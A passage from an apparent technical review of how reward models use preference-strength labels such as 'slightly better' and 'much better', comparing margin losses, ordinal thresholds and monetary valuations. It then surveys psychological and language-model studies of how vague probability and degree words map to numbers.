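Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This makes sense if strength labels mainly make up for a shortage of comparisons, since a reward model with enough pairs can learn from the choices alone that some differences matter more than others. The explanation would also fit HelpSteer2, where scaling the loss by preference strength helped, because that dataset is far smaller than Meta's.

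Other changes also limited how the margin could be used. Meta now trained only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", so margins could have distinguished only between these two labels, scored 3 and 2. For some prompts, annotators also edited the answer they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Annotators gave their strength labels to the original pair, so Meta would have needed another source for the margin between an answer and its edited version.

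Discarding weak labels is easier to defend if the choices behind them are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information, reports 75 comparisons that participants judged in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) when they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had first said "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. With so few cases, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Participants could also say "about the same", and switching to that counted as inconsistent, so 58.6 percent is further above chance agreement than it would be with only two options.

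Giving a smaller weight to choices that people repeat less often, instead of deleting them, would preserve some information. Some researchers avoid the labels entirely. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) describes margins based on the reward model's own confidence, as a substitute for expensive human annotation. This saves money, but a model that is confidently wrong about what people care about could set large margins for the wrong comparisons.

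### Learning the thresholds from the data

The ordinal regression method of Afsharrad and colleagues estimates the thresholds between labels instead of fixing a number for each label. Under the *ordered logit* model, the probability of a label is:

P(label) = σ(upper threshold − reward gap) − σ(lower threshold − reward gap)

Suppose Mira's band for "better" runs from 1.0 to 2.5. At a gap of 1.2, she says "better" with probability σ(1.3) − σ(−0.2) = 0.79 − 0.45 = 0.34. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual label. HelpSteer's seven levels require six thresholds. In the method's most successful version, the thresholds are symmetric, so "A is better" and "B is better" begin at the same distance from zero, and the method has only three numbers to learn.

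For a label in the middle of the scale, the loss is lowest at the centre of the band. Training on a "better" from Mira raises any reward gap below 1.75 and lowers any gap above it. The strongest label has no upper threshold, so the first term of the formula equals 1 and the loss becomes −log σ(reward gap − lower threshold). This is Llama 2's margin loss with a learned threshold in place of the 3. For weaker labels, unlike Llama 2's loss, ordinal regression also penalizes a gap so large that the rater would probably have used a stronger word.

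Learning the thresholds creates a new problem. If the model already puts every training pair in the right band, doubling all scores and thresholds moves each pair further from the edges of its band, so the loss falls. A gap of 1.75 in Mira's band from 1.0 to 2.5 gives "better" a probability of 0.36. If the gap and the thresholds are ten times larger, the probability is 0.999, although the model has learned nothing new about the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that in this case no finite scores and thresholds minimize the loss. In their experiments, the thresholds kept growing when nothing limited their size.

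They therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, to the loss. Values of λ below 0.1 made training unstable and values above 10 restricted the thresholds too much, so they chose values between 0.1 and 5 for each model and dataset. The method thus still depends on a number the developer picks. The data determine the relative spacing of the thresholds, but λ helps determine the overall size of the gaps.

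### Mixed results against fixed numbers

Across the same twelve combinations of base model, training data and benchmark, the symmetric version had the best average score in seven, and another ordinal version narrowly won an eighth. Methods with fixed numbers won the other four:

| Training data | Base model | Benchmark | Best fixed-number method | Best ordinal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | RewardBench | scaled, 80.0 | 78.3 |
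| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr-7B | RewardBench | soft label, 80.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | RewardBench | scaled, 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | RM-Bench | margin, 62.0 | 60.8 |

Most of these differences are small, and so are most of the wins for ordinal regression. All the experiments used the same random seed, so the tables don't show how much scores vary between runs. In a separate experiment with moved labels, Afsharrad and colleagues said that differences of up to 3.5 points on RewardBench were not meaningful. By that standard, only one of the seven wins is clearly larger than noise, the one for Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 (84.3 against 80.2).

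The case for learned thresholds is stronger when the task is to predict the label itself. On held-out comparisons, the model was exactly right 29.7 percent of the time and within one level 72.5 percent of the time. Based on the overall mix of HelpSteer2 labels, always answering 0 would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one level about 55 percent. Learned thresholds beat that baseline by a fair amount, though perhaps by less than the raw percentages suggest.

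The rival fixed-number models did worse than the constant guess, with at best 16.1 and 48.7 percent. Their thresholds may be partly to blame. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted these after training, on the same comparisons the models had trained on. Reward gaps tend to be larger on pairs a model has already seen, so the thresholds may be too far from zero for new pairs. Fitting them on fresh comparisons would have been a fairer test and might have narrowed the difference.

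On RewardBench, the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly and a Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 wrongly. The average score gap on those pairs was 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry model, which the researchers present as a large gain in reliability. This comparison needs similar caution, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing every Bradley–Terry score by five would cut that model's average error to 0.77 without changing any rankings. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

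### Moving every label by one level

Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one level to imitate annotators who consistently overrate or underrate strength, and the RewardBench average barely changed. But each label moved up or down at random, so a 2 was equally likely to become a 1 or a 3, and the errors largely cancelled out except at the ends of the scale.

The coin flips also never reversed a preference. A label of 1 could become 0 or 2 but not −1, so it is unsurprising that the RewardBench average held up. The model also predicted the original strength labels about as well as before. That result is more impressive, but it covers only random noise, not consistent errors such as those of an annotator who always chooses one label too low.

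If all annotators made that error, learned thresholds could compensate for it. The threshold for "better" would move up, and the reward gaps could stay the same. Fixed margins can't adjust this way, so the ordinal method has an advantage here.

Shared thresholds can't correct for a shift that affects only some annotators. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2 in both Mira's country and Tom's, but people say "better" from 1.0 in Mira's and from 1.5 in Tom's. People then choose "better" or something stronger 73 percent of the time in Mira's country and 62 percent in Tom's. A model with one shared threshold of 1.25 can match both figures only by assigning gaps of 2.25 and 1.75, respectively. If the two countries write in different languages, the model can learn these different gaps from the language of the prompt. It would then treat good answers as less valuable in Tom's language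 because people there use "better" more sparingly.

If the two annotators work in the same language, the reward model has no information about which of them chose the label, so it learns a compromise between their uses of it.

Separate thresholds for each language would add only three numbers per language in the symmetric version. It is harder to tell milder wording apart from smaller differences between answers. The rate at which raters disagree about which answer is better could help, because it depends on the size of the difference and not on the threshold for calling an answer "better". If two groups disagree equally often but one uses milder words, their thresholds probably differ. This method requires several raters per pair, and it fails if one group is less careful. The coin-flip experiment doesn't test any of this.

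### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues assume that labels are correct on average once converted into numbers between 0 and 1, and they don't estimate thresholds. If 80 percent of the population would prefer answer A, the labels for that pair should average 0.8. On a scale where "worse" is 0, "same" is 0.5 and "better" is 1, this would hold if, for example, 40 percent of annotators said "same" and 60 percent said "better". They call the assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

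Given this assumption, they proved that every scale leads to the same loss on average, and that finer scales make training less prone to overfitting. They also trained small reward models with the soft-label loss. A one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7 percent on RewardBench with two labels, 80.2 with three and 81.0 with five. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 82.4 percent with two labels and 85.8 with either three or five. Most of the improvement came from allowing a tie, and adding "slightly better" made little further difference.

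Liu and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of a larger reward model instead of having people choose them, and designed them to be correct on average. The experiment shows what unbiased labels can do, but does not establish whether human labels are unbiased.

There is good reason to doubt it, because annotators who share an understanding of "slightly better" can all be wrong in the same direction. Their errors wouldn't cancel out as those of the people guessing the ox's weight did, and adding more annotators wouldn't help. In the earlier typo example, 99 people in a hundred slightly prefer the clean answer. If "slightly better" stands for 0.75 and the one dissenter's "slightly worse" for 0.25, the labels average 0.745, and the target gap is 1.1 instead of 4.6.

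A gap of 1.1 is a very inaccurate prediction of how many people prefer the answer without the typo, but it may be the better measure of how much they care about the typo.

### Comparing preferences with each other

Raters can also express strength without any words for it. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a rater two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. The gap of the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

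loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number at each step. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker preference.

Raters don't need thresholds to say which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose Mira and Tom both prefer one answer about the leaking tap by 1.2 and one answer about photosynthesis by 0.4. They may label these preferences differently, but both will say that the tap preference is stronger. Asking for this comparison would therefore remove much of the shift and spread between raters. Raters would have to read more, since each question involves four answers instead of two, but Chittepu and colleagues think people will find the judgment natural.

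They tested the idea with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models scored the answers. In one experiment they derived the rankings from those scores, and in another GPT-4.1-mini ranked preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. The table compares a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with different losses. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, and the win rate is how often a separate reward model scored its answers above those of plain DPO.

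| Method | Accuracy, score-based rankings | Win rate, score-based rankings | Accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini rankings | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Margins from scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Loss scaled by scores | 72.1 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Ranked preferences | 71.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

Ranked preferences produced the best answers in both experiments, but led clearly only in the second. Their effect on the model's ability to judge answers was less consistent. With the score-based rankings, ranked preferences had the best overall RewardBench score, 78.9 against 77.5 for the next best method, but were no more accurate than plain DPO on held-out pairs. With the GPT-4.1-mini rankings, all methods scored between 73.1 and 73.8 on RewardBench, and scaling had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs.

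Scaling did well at ranking answers but badly at improving them. In the earlier comparisons, NVIDIA's 92.7 for the scaled loss and most of the results for ordinal regression come from ranking tests, so the loss that scores highest on RewardBench may not train the best chatbot. The evidence is only suggestive, because DPO has no separate reward model and the scores in UltraFeedback are finer than verbal labels.

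How preferences were chosen for comparison also made a large difference. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy rose to 80.0 percent but the win rate fell to 57.8 percent. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model learned too much from weak and noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones. The experiments used no human raters, so it is still unknown whether people rank preferences more consistently than they label them.

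### Asking what a better answer is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask people to express the strength of their preferences in money. They first prove that no training method that uses only the direction of each preference can always find the model people like best. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons even though model A is far more valuable.

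The proof concerns data without strength labels, and verbal labels would help here. If "much better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, model A wins by 3 to 2. But if model B had better style on four prompts, it would win by 4 to 3, even though by the original values it would take more than 500 such improvements to outweigh the medical one. "Much better" has no upper limit, so it applies to both dangerous errors and ordinary ones, and no choice of numbers for three labels can fully fix that.

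Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The labelers estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer. Training then minimises the squared difference between the stated amount and the gap between the two answers' rewards, so a gap of 5 should mean five times the improvement of a gap of 1.

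A model trained this way predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 percent less squared error than one trained only on the choices. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only the first model had learned to predict amounts, but it does show that the amounts are not just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers.

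They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument seems weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair but doesn't specify how gaps should be distributed across thousands of different pairs.

Money is also an imperfect scale. The labelers didn't actually pay, so naming a high amount cost them nothing. People also differ in how freely they spend, just as Mira and Tom differ in how they use "better". Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale, but it assumes that all labelers care equally about the quality of answers, so someone who finds most differences trivial has as much influence as someone who finds them important.

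## How people and language models turn vague words into numbers

When Meta chose 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", it was guessing what those words mean to the people who use them. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what people mean by words for probability. They usually show people a phrase such as "quite likely" and ask what percentage it stands for.

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people what probabilities they attached to 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but some apparently opposite phrases were not symmetric around 50 percent. "Quite likely" came out at 79 percent, 21 points below certainty, and "quite unlikely" at 11 percent, 11 points above zero, which makes "unlikely" the stronger word. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative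 Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry in positive and negative phrases generally, except those built on "chance".

HelpSteer avoids this problem because its annotators use the same words whichever answer they prefer. A scale that puts "slightly better" at 0.75 and "slightly worse" at 0.25, as in the earlier typo example, assumes that "worse" is as strong as "better". The probability studies give a reason to check that assumption, though they don't show that it is false.

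### The same order but different numbers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mostly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly across studies, despite differences in instructions and question formats. "Always" averaged 98 percent, "certain" 95 percent, and "never" and "impossible" 1 percent each.

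"Possible" was an exception. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), who used the 1990 averages to test language models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report that some people take it to mean barely above zero and others about 50 percent. The human average is about 37 percent, but probably few of the people surveyed took the word to mean that.

Individuals can disagree even when group averages are stable, and the averages can change while the order of the expressions stays the same. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked three groups of medical professionals about 12 expressions and found that the groups' medians were almost the same. They also compared their averages for seven of the expressions with those from an earlier study, and found the same order but different numbers.

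Dhami and Wallsten found that participants had very different vocabularies for probability, but a phrase's rank within one person's vocabulary was a good guide to what the equally ranked phrase meant to someone else. If Mira's third-strongest phrase is "a good chance" and Tom's is "probably", the two phrases should mean about the same.

A preference form gives everyone the same labels in the same order, so Mira and Tom always have the same second-strongest word. If the finding carries over, a short printed list should produce less disagreement than letting people choose their own words. A 1991 experiment, described by Wallsten and Budescu (1995) in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, also suggests this. People agreed more about 19 probability phrases when they saw them in order than when they saw them shuffled.

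### How much one person's meaning varies

In another experiment covered by that review, 20 people came up with 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities shown as sectors on a wheel of chance. In about half of the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person from occasion to occasion than it did between people.

Corrections that treat each rater as having a private but fixed scale therefore solve only part of the problem. Comparing Mira's labels only with her other labels removes the difference between her scale and Tom's, but not the difference between her own scale on Monday and on Friday. Only repeated judgments or more raters can average that out.

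Wallsten and Budescu treat the meaning of a phrase as a curve, called a *membership function*, that shows how well each probability fits the phrase, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Suppose that for Mira "likely" fits 60 percent to a degree of 0.4, 70 percent to a degree of 1, 80 percent to 0.8 and 90 percent to 0.3. If she has to name one number, a natural candidate is the average weighted by fit:

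best number = (60 × 0.4 + 70 × 1 + 80 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.3) / (0.4 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 74 percent

The 74 doesn't show how wide the curve is. When researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the median range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

The curves also differ in shape. For "unlikely", 67 percent rose to a peak and then fell, so a chance of one in a thousand might be too small for the word. Another 25 percent kept rising as the probability approached zero, which makes one in a thousand a perfect example. Raters could similarly disagree about whether "better" still fits when one answer is enormously better. Adding a stronger label may not resolve that disagreement. In one study, the curves for words like "likely" stayed the same when the list also included "very likely", although people then chose "likely" less often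 as the best description of some events.

### Common events and rare ones

The number a word stands for also depends on how common the event is, which psychologists call its *base rate*. Wallsten and colleagues tested this in 1986 with professional weather forecasters, who had an official definition of "chance". The US National Weather Service allowed the word in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50 percent.

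The forecasters then read medical statements. On average, they interpreted "chance" as 39 percent when the statement was about whether an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained, and as 18 percent when it was about life-threatening effects from a flu shot. They had used the word's official definition in rain forecasts for years, but its meaning still varied in other contexts. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated".

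*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports an experiment in which students read forecasts that differed only in how common the event was (its base rate). The base rate strongly affected the numbers students gave for neutral and high words, such as "possible" and "usually", and had much less effect on those for low words, such as "rarely". The numbers looked like some kind of average of the word's own meaning and the base rate. For example, if "likely" alone means 70 percent and the event happens 10 percent of the time, an equally weighted average would be 40 percent.

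Frequency words are much like probability words in that the number people attach to them depends on the event's base rate. "Often" presumably means more times a year for headaches than for earthquakes. For preference labels, the nearest thing to a base rate is how far apart two answers usually are. If the probability results carry over, which is a guess, an annotator who has spent a week on near-identical answers may say "much better" about a difference they would have called "better" the week before.

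### How far printed definitions help

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words in a table. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as intended. The researchers gave 223 people 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

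One group of 65 people saw only the sentences, while another group of 67 could also open the panel's table whenever they liked. The figures below show how many people in each group gave lowest and highest values that both fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
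| Unlikely | under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The table roughly doubled agreement, but it remained very low. The test is strict, since a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85 to 100 percent fails it. But the results are poor even by a lenient standard. About half of the readers in both groups gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely above 10 percent, so the table barely helped with that phrase.

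Most people also put some of the terms in the wrong order, with an average of 1.8 reversals without the table and 1.7 with it. People evidently agree less on the order of the terms when they read them in sentences about different events than when they read them in isolation. Awkward wording is probably not the main cause of the reversals, because readings didn't differ systematically between sentences with the same term. Some sentences were awkward, though, such as one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

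The errors tend towards the middle of the scale. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public read "very unlikely" in the panel's reports as 41 percent on average. Some of this may come from the scale itself, because someone who means 5 percent and answers carelessly can err much further upwards than downwards.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. Here too, laypeople read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and the pattern varied little across samples. Another group read sentences that included the numerical definitions, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings matched the definitions better, separated the terms more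 clearly and differed less between languages.

Showing the number beside the words may not have changed what the words meant to readers, who could ignore "very likely" and use "greater than 90%". That may not matter to a developer, whose aim is to record the intended strength of each preference. A definition printed next to each label on the rating form should work better than the same definition in a separate guideline document.

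Choosing definitions that match ordinary usage helps too. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an analysis that derived new cut-offs from what American respondents said the words meant in daily life. When researchers applied these cut-offs to Australian and British readings of the climate sentences, about 40 percent fell in the right range, compared with 26 percent under the official cut-offs. The official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow and too extreme.

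Preference annotators have more opportunity to learn a definition than volunteers in a 45-minute experiment, so HelpSteer's guidelines may well work better than the panel's table. But the forecasters' example suggests that annotators who learn a definition on one kind of question, such as general chat, may not keep applying it when they move to another, such as code.

### Adverbs as multipliers

Most preference labels consist of an adverb and an adjective, so it would help to know what the adverb does. The psychologist Norman Cliff found in 1959 that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's strength, as Tabach (2026) recounts in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*. If 0 stands for a neutral opinion, the basic rule is:

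strength of phrase = multiplier of adverb × strength of adjective

Suppose "pleasant" has a strength of 2, "slightly" a multiplier of 0.5 and "very" a multiplier of 1.25. Then "slightly pleasant" has a strength of 1 and "very pleasant" a strength of 2.5. The key claim is that "very" keeps its multiplier with other adjectives, so "very unpleasant" is also 1.25 times as strong as "unpleasant".

Under the rule, two multipliers determine the spacing of preference labels. Storing the labels as 1, 2 and 3 means assuming that "slightly" halves the value of "better" and that "much" multiplies it by 1.5. The rough reward gaps implied by Meta's Llama 2 accuracies (0.40, 0.70 and 1.33) would make the multiplier 0.57 for "slightly" and 1.9 for "significantly".

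The rule that "very" multiplies a word's distance from neutral by a fixed amount fails for probability words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled three studies and a meta-analysis into a table of human readings for 115 phrases. The table puts "likely" at 65.5 percent and "very likely" at 85.3 percent, so "very" multiplies the distance from a neutral 50 percent by 2.3. "Unlikely" is at 19.8 percent and "very unlikely" at 11.6 percent, a multiplier of only 1.3. The multiplier can't be 2.3 here because that would put "very unlikely" below zero.

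Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule that keeps values between 0 and 100. Adding "very" to a phrase halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Negating the phrase also halves that distance, but places the result at the opposite end. "Likely" is 34.5 points below 100, so "very likely" should be about 17 points below 100 and "unlikely" about 17 points above 0.

| Phrase | Halving rule | Pooled human reading |
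|---|---|---|
| very likely | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| very probable | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| very unlikely | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| unlikely | 17.3 | 19.8 |
| improbable | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| not possible | 26.8 | 10.0 |

The rule is within three points for everything except "not possible", which people read as nearly "impossible". (The pooled table may contain some of the ratings behind the rule, so this isn't an independent test.)

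"Quite" follows neither rule. In the pooled table it strengthens "likely", from 65.5 to 71.7, but weakens "probable", from 68.2 to 60.0, and "unlikely", from 19.8 to 24.5. Pooling may explain some of this, since Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put "quite unlikely" at 11. The table also puts "absolutely certain" below "certain", an order that any single group of readers is unlikely to have given. Duan and colleagues combined percentages, ranges and ratings on a seven-point scale, so a difference of a few points between two phrases may only reflect which study each came from.

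A scale from "equally good" to "much better" has no obvious upper end, so the simple multiplier may suit it better than it suits probabilities. A five-point scale that ends at "excellent" is more like a probability scale, which has a fixed upper end.

### How nineteen models read eleven phrases

Petridis and colleagues gave 11 of the classic phrases to 19 language models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and small open models such as Mistral-7B. Each model received each phrase ten times and had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100.

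The models' average numbers put the phrases in the same order as people's did. The models were nearly unanimous on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and disagreed most about "possible", as people do. But their numbers were generally higher than the human ones from 1990. The next table shows the gaps and a second comparison against the pooled table of Duan and colleagues. Petridis and colleagues report totals for pairs of opposites, so most rows show the average of two words.

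| Phrases | Models | 1990 norms | Gap | Pooled table | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible | 51 | 37 | +14 | 46 | +5 |
| unlikely, likely | 47.9 | 42.5 | +5.4 | 42.7 | +5.2 |
| improbable, probable | 45.6 | 42.0 | +3.6 | 41.4 | +4.3 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 47.9 | 46.5 | +1.4 | 48.5 | −0.6 |
| impossible, certain | 50.0 | 49.0 | +1.0 | 48.1 | +1.9 |

The models give higher numbers than people do for "likely", "probable" and their opposites in both sets of human data. The gap for "possible" shrinks by two thirds from one set to the other, as one would expect, because the human average for that word depends on how many people from each camp took part. There is no clear gap for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

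Models overrated both positive and negative words. The study's abstract singles out the negative ones, but the evidence that models overrated them more is thin. The extra inflation for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9. It was on the edge of statistical significance and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. Each model saw only one wording of the question, so part of the general upward shift could come from the prompt.

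Asking for explanations usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it increased the differences between models and did not remove the upward shift. In a few cases the explanations led to badly wrong numbers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50 percent, and once at 90. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 after estimating how rarely the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

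When a word is attached to a claim rather than read in isolation, models do something similar to the forecasters and students. Catarina Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models read the same phrase as a higher probability when they believe the statement it describes, and that this effect is substantially larger in models than in people. A judge model that reads another rater's "much better" might likewise mix the rater's opinion with its own, though nobody in these studies tested that.

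### Reading a word and using it

The numbers that Duan and colleagues report for models seem at first to contradict the upward shift. GPT-4o, one of the 19 models, has lower numbers than people for "almost certain" (67.7 percent against 92), "very likely" (35.5 against 85.3), and "likely" (0 against 65.5). Its numbers are higher for a few phrases, such as "I think" (71 against 63).

Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using words of uncertainty, then fitted a number to each word so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. A value of 0 for "likely" means roughly that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used the word. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o what "likely" means, and it could still read the word as 70 percent when somebody else uses it, so the two studies neither confirm nor contradict each other.

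The fitted numbers are also unreliable. They come from only 300 questions per dataset, so many words must have appeared just a few times. Eight entries for GPT-4o, including "very likely", "typically" and "because", share the value 35.5. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" gets 99.7 percent and "highly likely" gets 0.8 percent, although "highly likely" is the stronger phrase in English.

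The more solid result is that, with the human table, a model's words of uncertainty predicted its correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where a correct answer got a higher score than a wrong one only 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using fitted numbers instead of the human table raised this to around 60 percent.

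Feedback-conditioned training depends on how a model interprets a word like "excellent", and a judge model's verdicts depend on when it uses the word. A developer who checks one of these learns little about the other.

Petridis and colleagues tested whether language models are consistent when they turn numbers into words and words into numbers. They gave each model a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word that describes it, and then asked separately what number that word stands for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15.0. Four models, all small, were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point error they would have had by answering 50 every time. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family.

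Some error is unavoidable with a limited vocabulary. If k words divide the scale into equal bands and each word reads back as the middle of its band, every band is 100/k points wide and a random number lies a quarter of that width from the middle on average:

smallest average error = 25 / k

If strengths are spread evenly over the range, the error is at least 1.7 points with 15 words and at least 8.3 with three, the number of strengths that HelpSteer offers in each direction. These figures include only the error from compressing strengths into words, not any from raters or readers misunderstanding the words.

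### Ten words for "more"

Tabach tested how a language model acts on degree words. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed a fictional job whose working time was split among three tasks. It read an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and used a software tool to set the new share of time. The instructions differed only in the degree word. Tabach tested each of ten words 30 times, with the model's randomness set to zero.

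The ten words produced five typical values:

| Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | between 60% and 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

Haiku gave exactly 50 percent for the four weak words in all 120 runs. It gave a lower number for "moderately" than for "slightly", perhaps because it interpreted "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate. With more randomness, the answers spread out a little but still didn't reflect the fine distinctions between the words.

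This looks like severe compression, but the instruction didn't say how much time the architects already spent on innovation. Tabach also didn't test a version without a degree word, so 50 percent may be what Haiku picks whenever it is asked for more. When the prompt gave a starting share of 10 percent or less, stronger words quite reliably led to larger shares, so Haiku can distinguish weak words from strong ones when given a starting point.

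The typical gap between weaker and stronger words shrank at higher starting shares. It was about 40 points when the starting share was 0 or 5 percent, 5 points at 50 percent, and zero at 75 percent, where all ten words led to 80. Across all runs, starting share explained about 78 percent of the variation in rank, and word choice explained 8 percent.

That comparison understates how much the word matters. The outcome was the final share, and any increase from 75 percent has to end above 75. If a model always added 5 points for "slightly" and 15 for "drastically", each word would have a fixed meaning, but the starting share would still explain most of the variation. The average also hides a reversal at starting shares up to 25 percent, where the word explained 65 percent of the variation and the starting share 12.5 percent. The shrinking gap is better evidence that meaning depends on the starting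 share, because at 75 percent there was still room for ten different answers.

Near the limit, Haiku sometimes made no change. Starting from 89 percent, it always made a small increase for the weak words and for "moderately", but it never changed the number for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". "Dramatically" and "drastically" had given the same number in the first test, but here "dramatically" led to a change in only one of 30 runs, while "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30, usually to about 91 percent.

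The experiment tested one small model on one invented task, using only requests for increases. Tabach ordered the ten words by judgment, guided by a standard English grammar whose lists include only three of them. No people did the task. If people also treat "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" as the same, Haiku lost no distinction that a human reader would have kept.

### From "likely" to "better"

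People rank vague words more consistently than they assign numbers to them, and they change the numbers to suit the context. This holds for both probability and frequency words, so it probably holds for quality words too. Ratings of "good" and similar adjectives vary by country, which also suggests that it does.

The numbers for probability words don't carry over to preference labels. "Very" moves "likely" from about 66 to 85 percent, but that doesn't show how far "much" moves "better", because nobody can count how often an answer is better the way they can count rainy days. Annotators also see both answers when they choose a label, whereas someone who reads that heat waves are "very likely" has only the word to go on and may therefore rely more on background beliefs.

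Most of these studies also asked people to interpret words that someone else had chosen, while annotators choose the words themselves. Two experiments in Wallsten and Budescu's review compared these roles and found that readers generally assigned values closer to 50 percent than the writers had intended. If the same is true of quality words, a language model that learns from phrases such as "much better" could interpret them as weaker than the annotators intended. A reward model that represents "much better" as 3 would avoid this problem because it doesn't interpret the phrase.

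The probability studies apply most directly when a developer defines a label as the percentage of people who would prefer the answer, as Liu and colleagues propose. Readers of the climate reports interpreted strong words as milder than their official definitions. Annotators who did the same would use "much better" for pairs on which, say, 80 percent of people agree, even if the guidelines reserve it for 95 percent. The target reward gap for those pairs would be 2.9 instead of 1.4, and the error would grow with the strength of the label.

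## How the numbers and endpoints on a scale change its labels

Many rating scales have verbal labels only at their two ends, with numbers in between. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) found that people answer quite differently when the numbers run from 0 to 10 than when they run from −5 to +5, even though both scales have eleven steps and the same labels at the ends.

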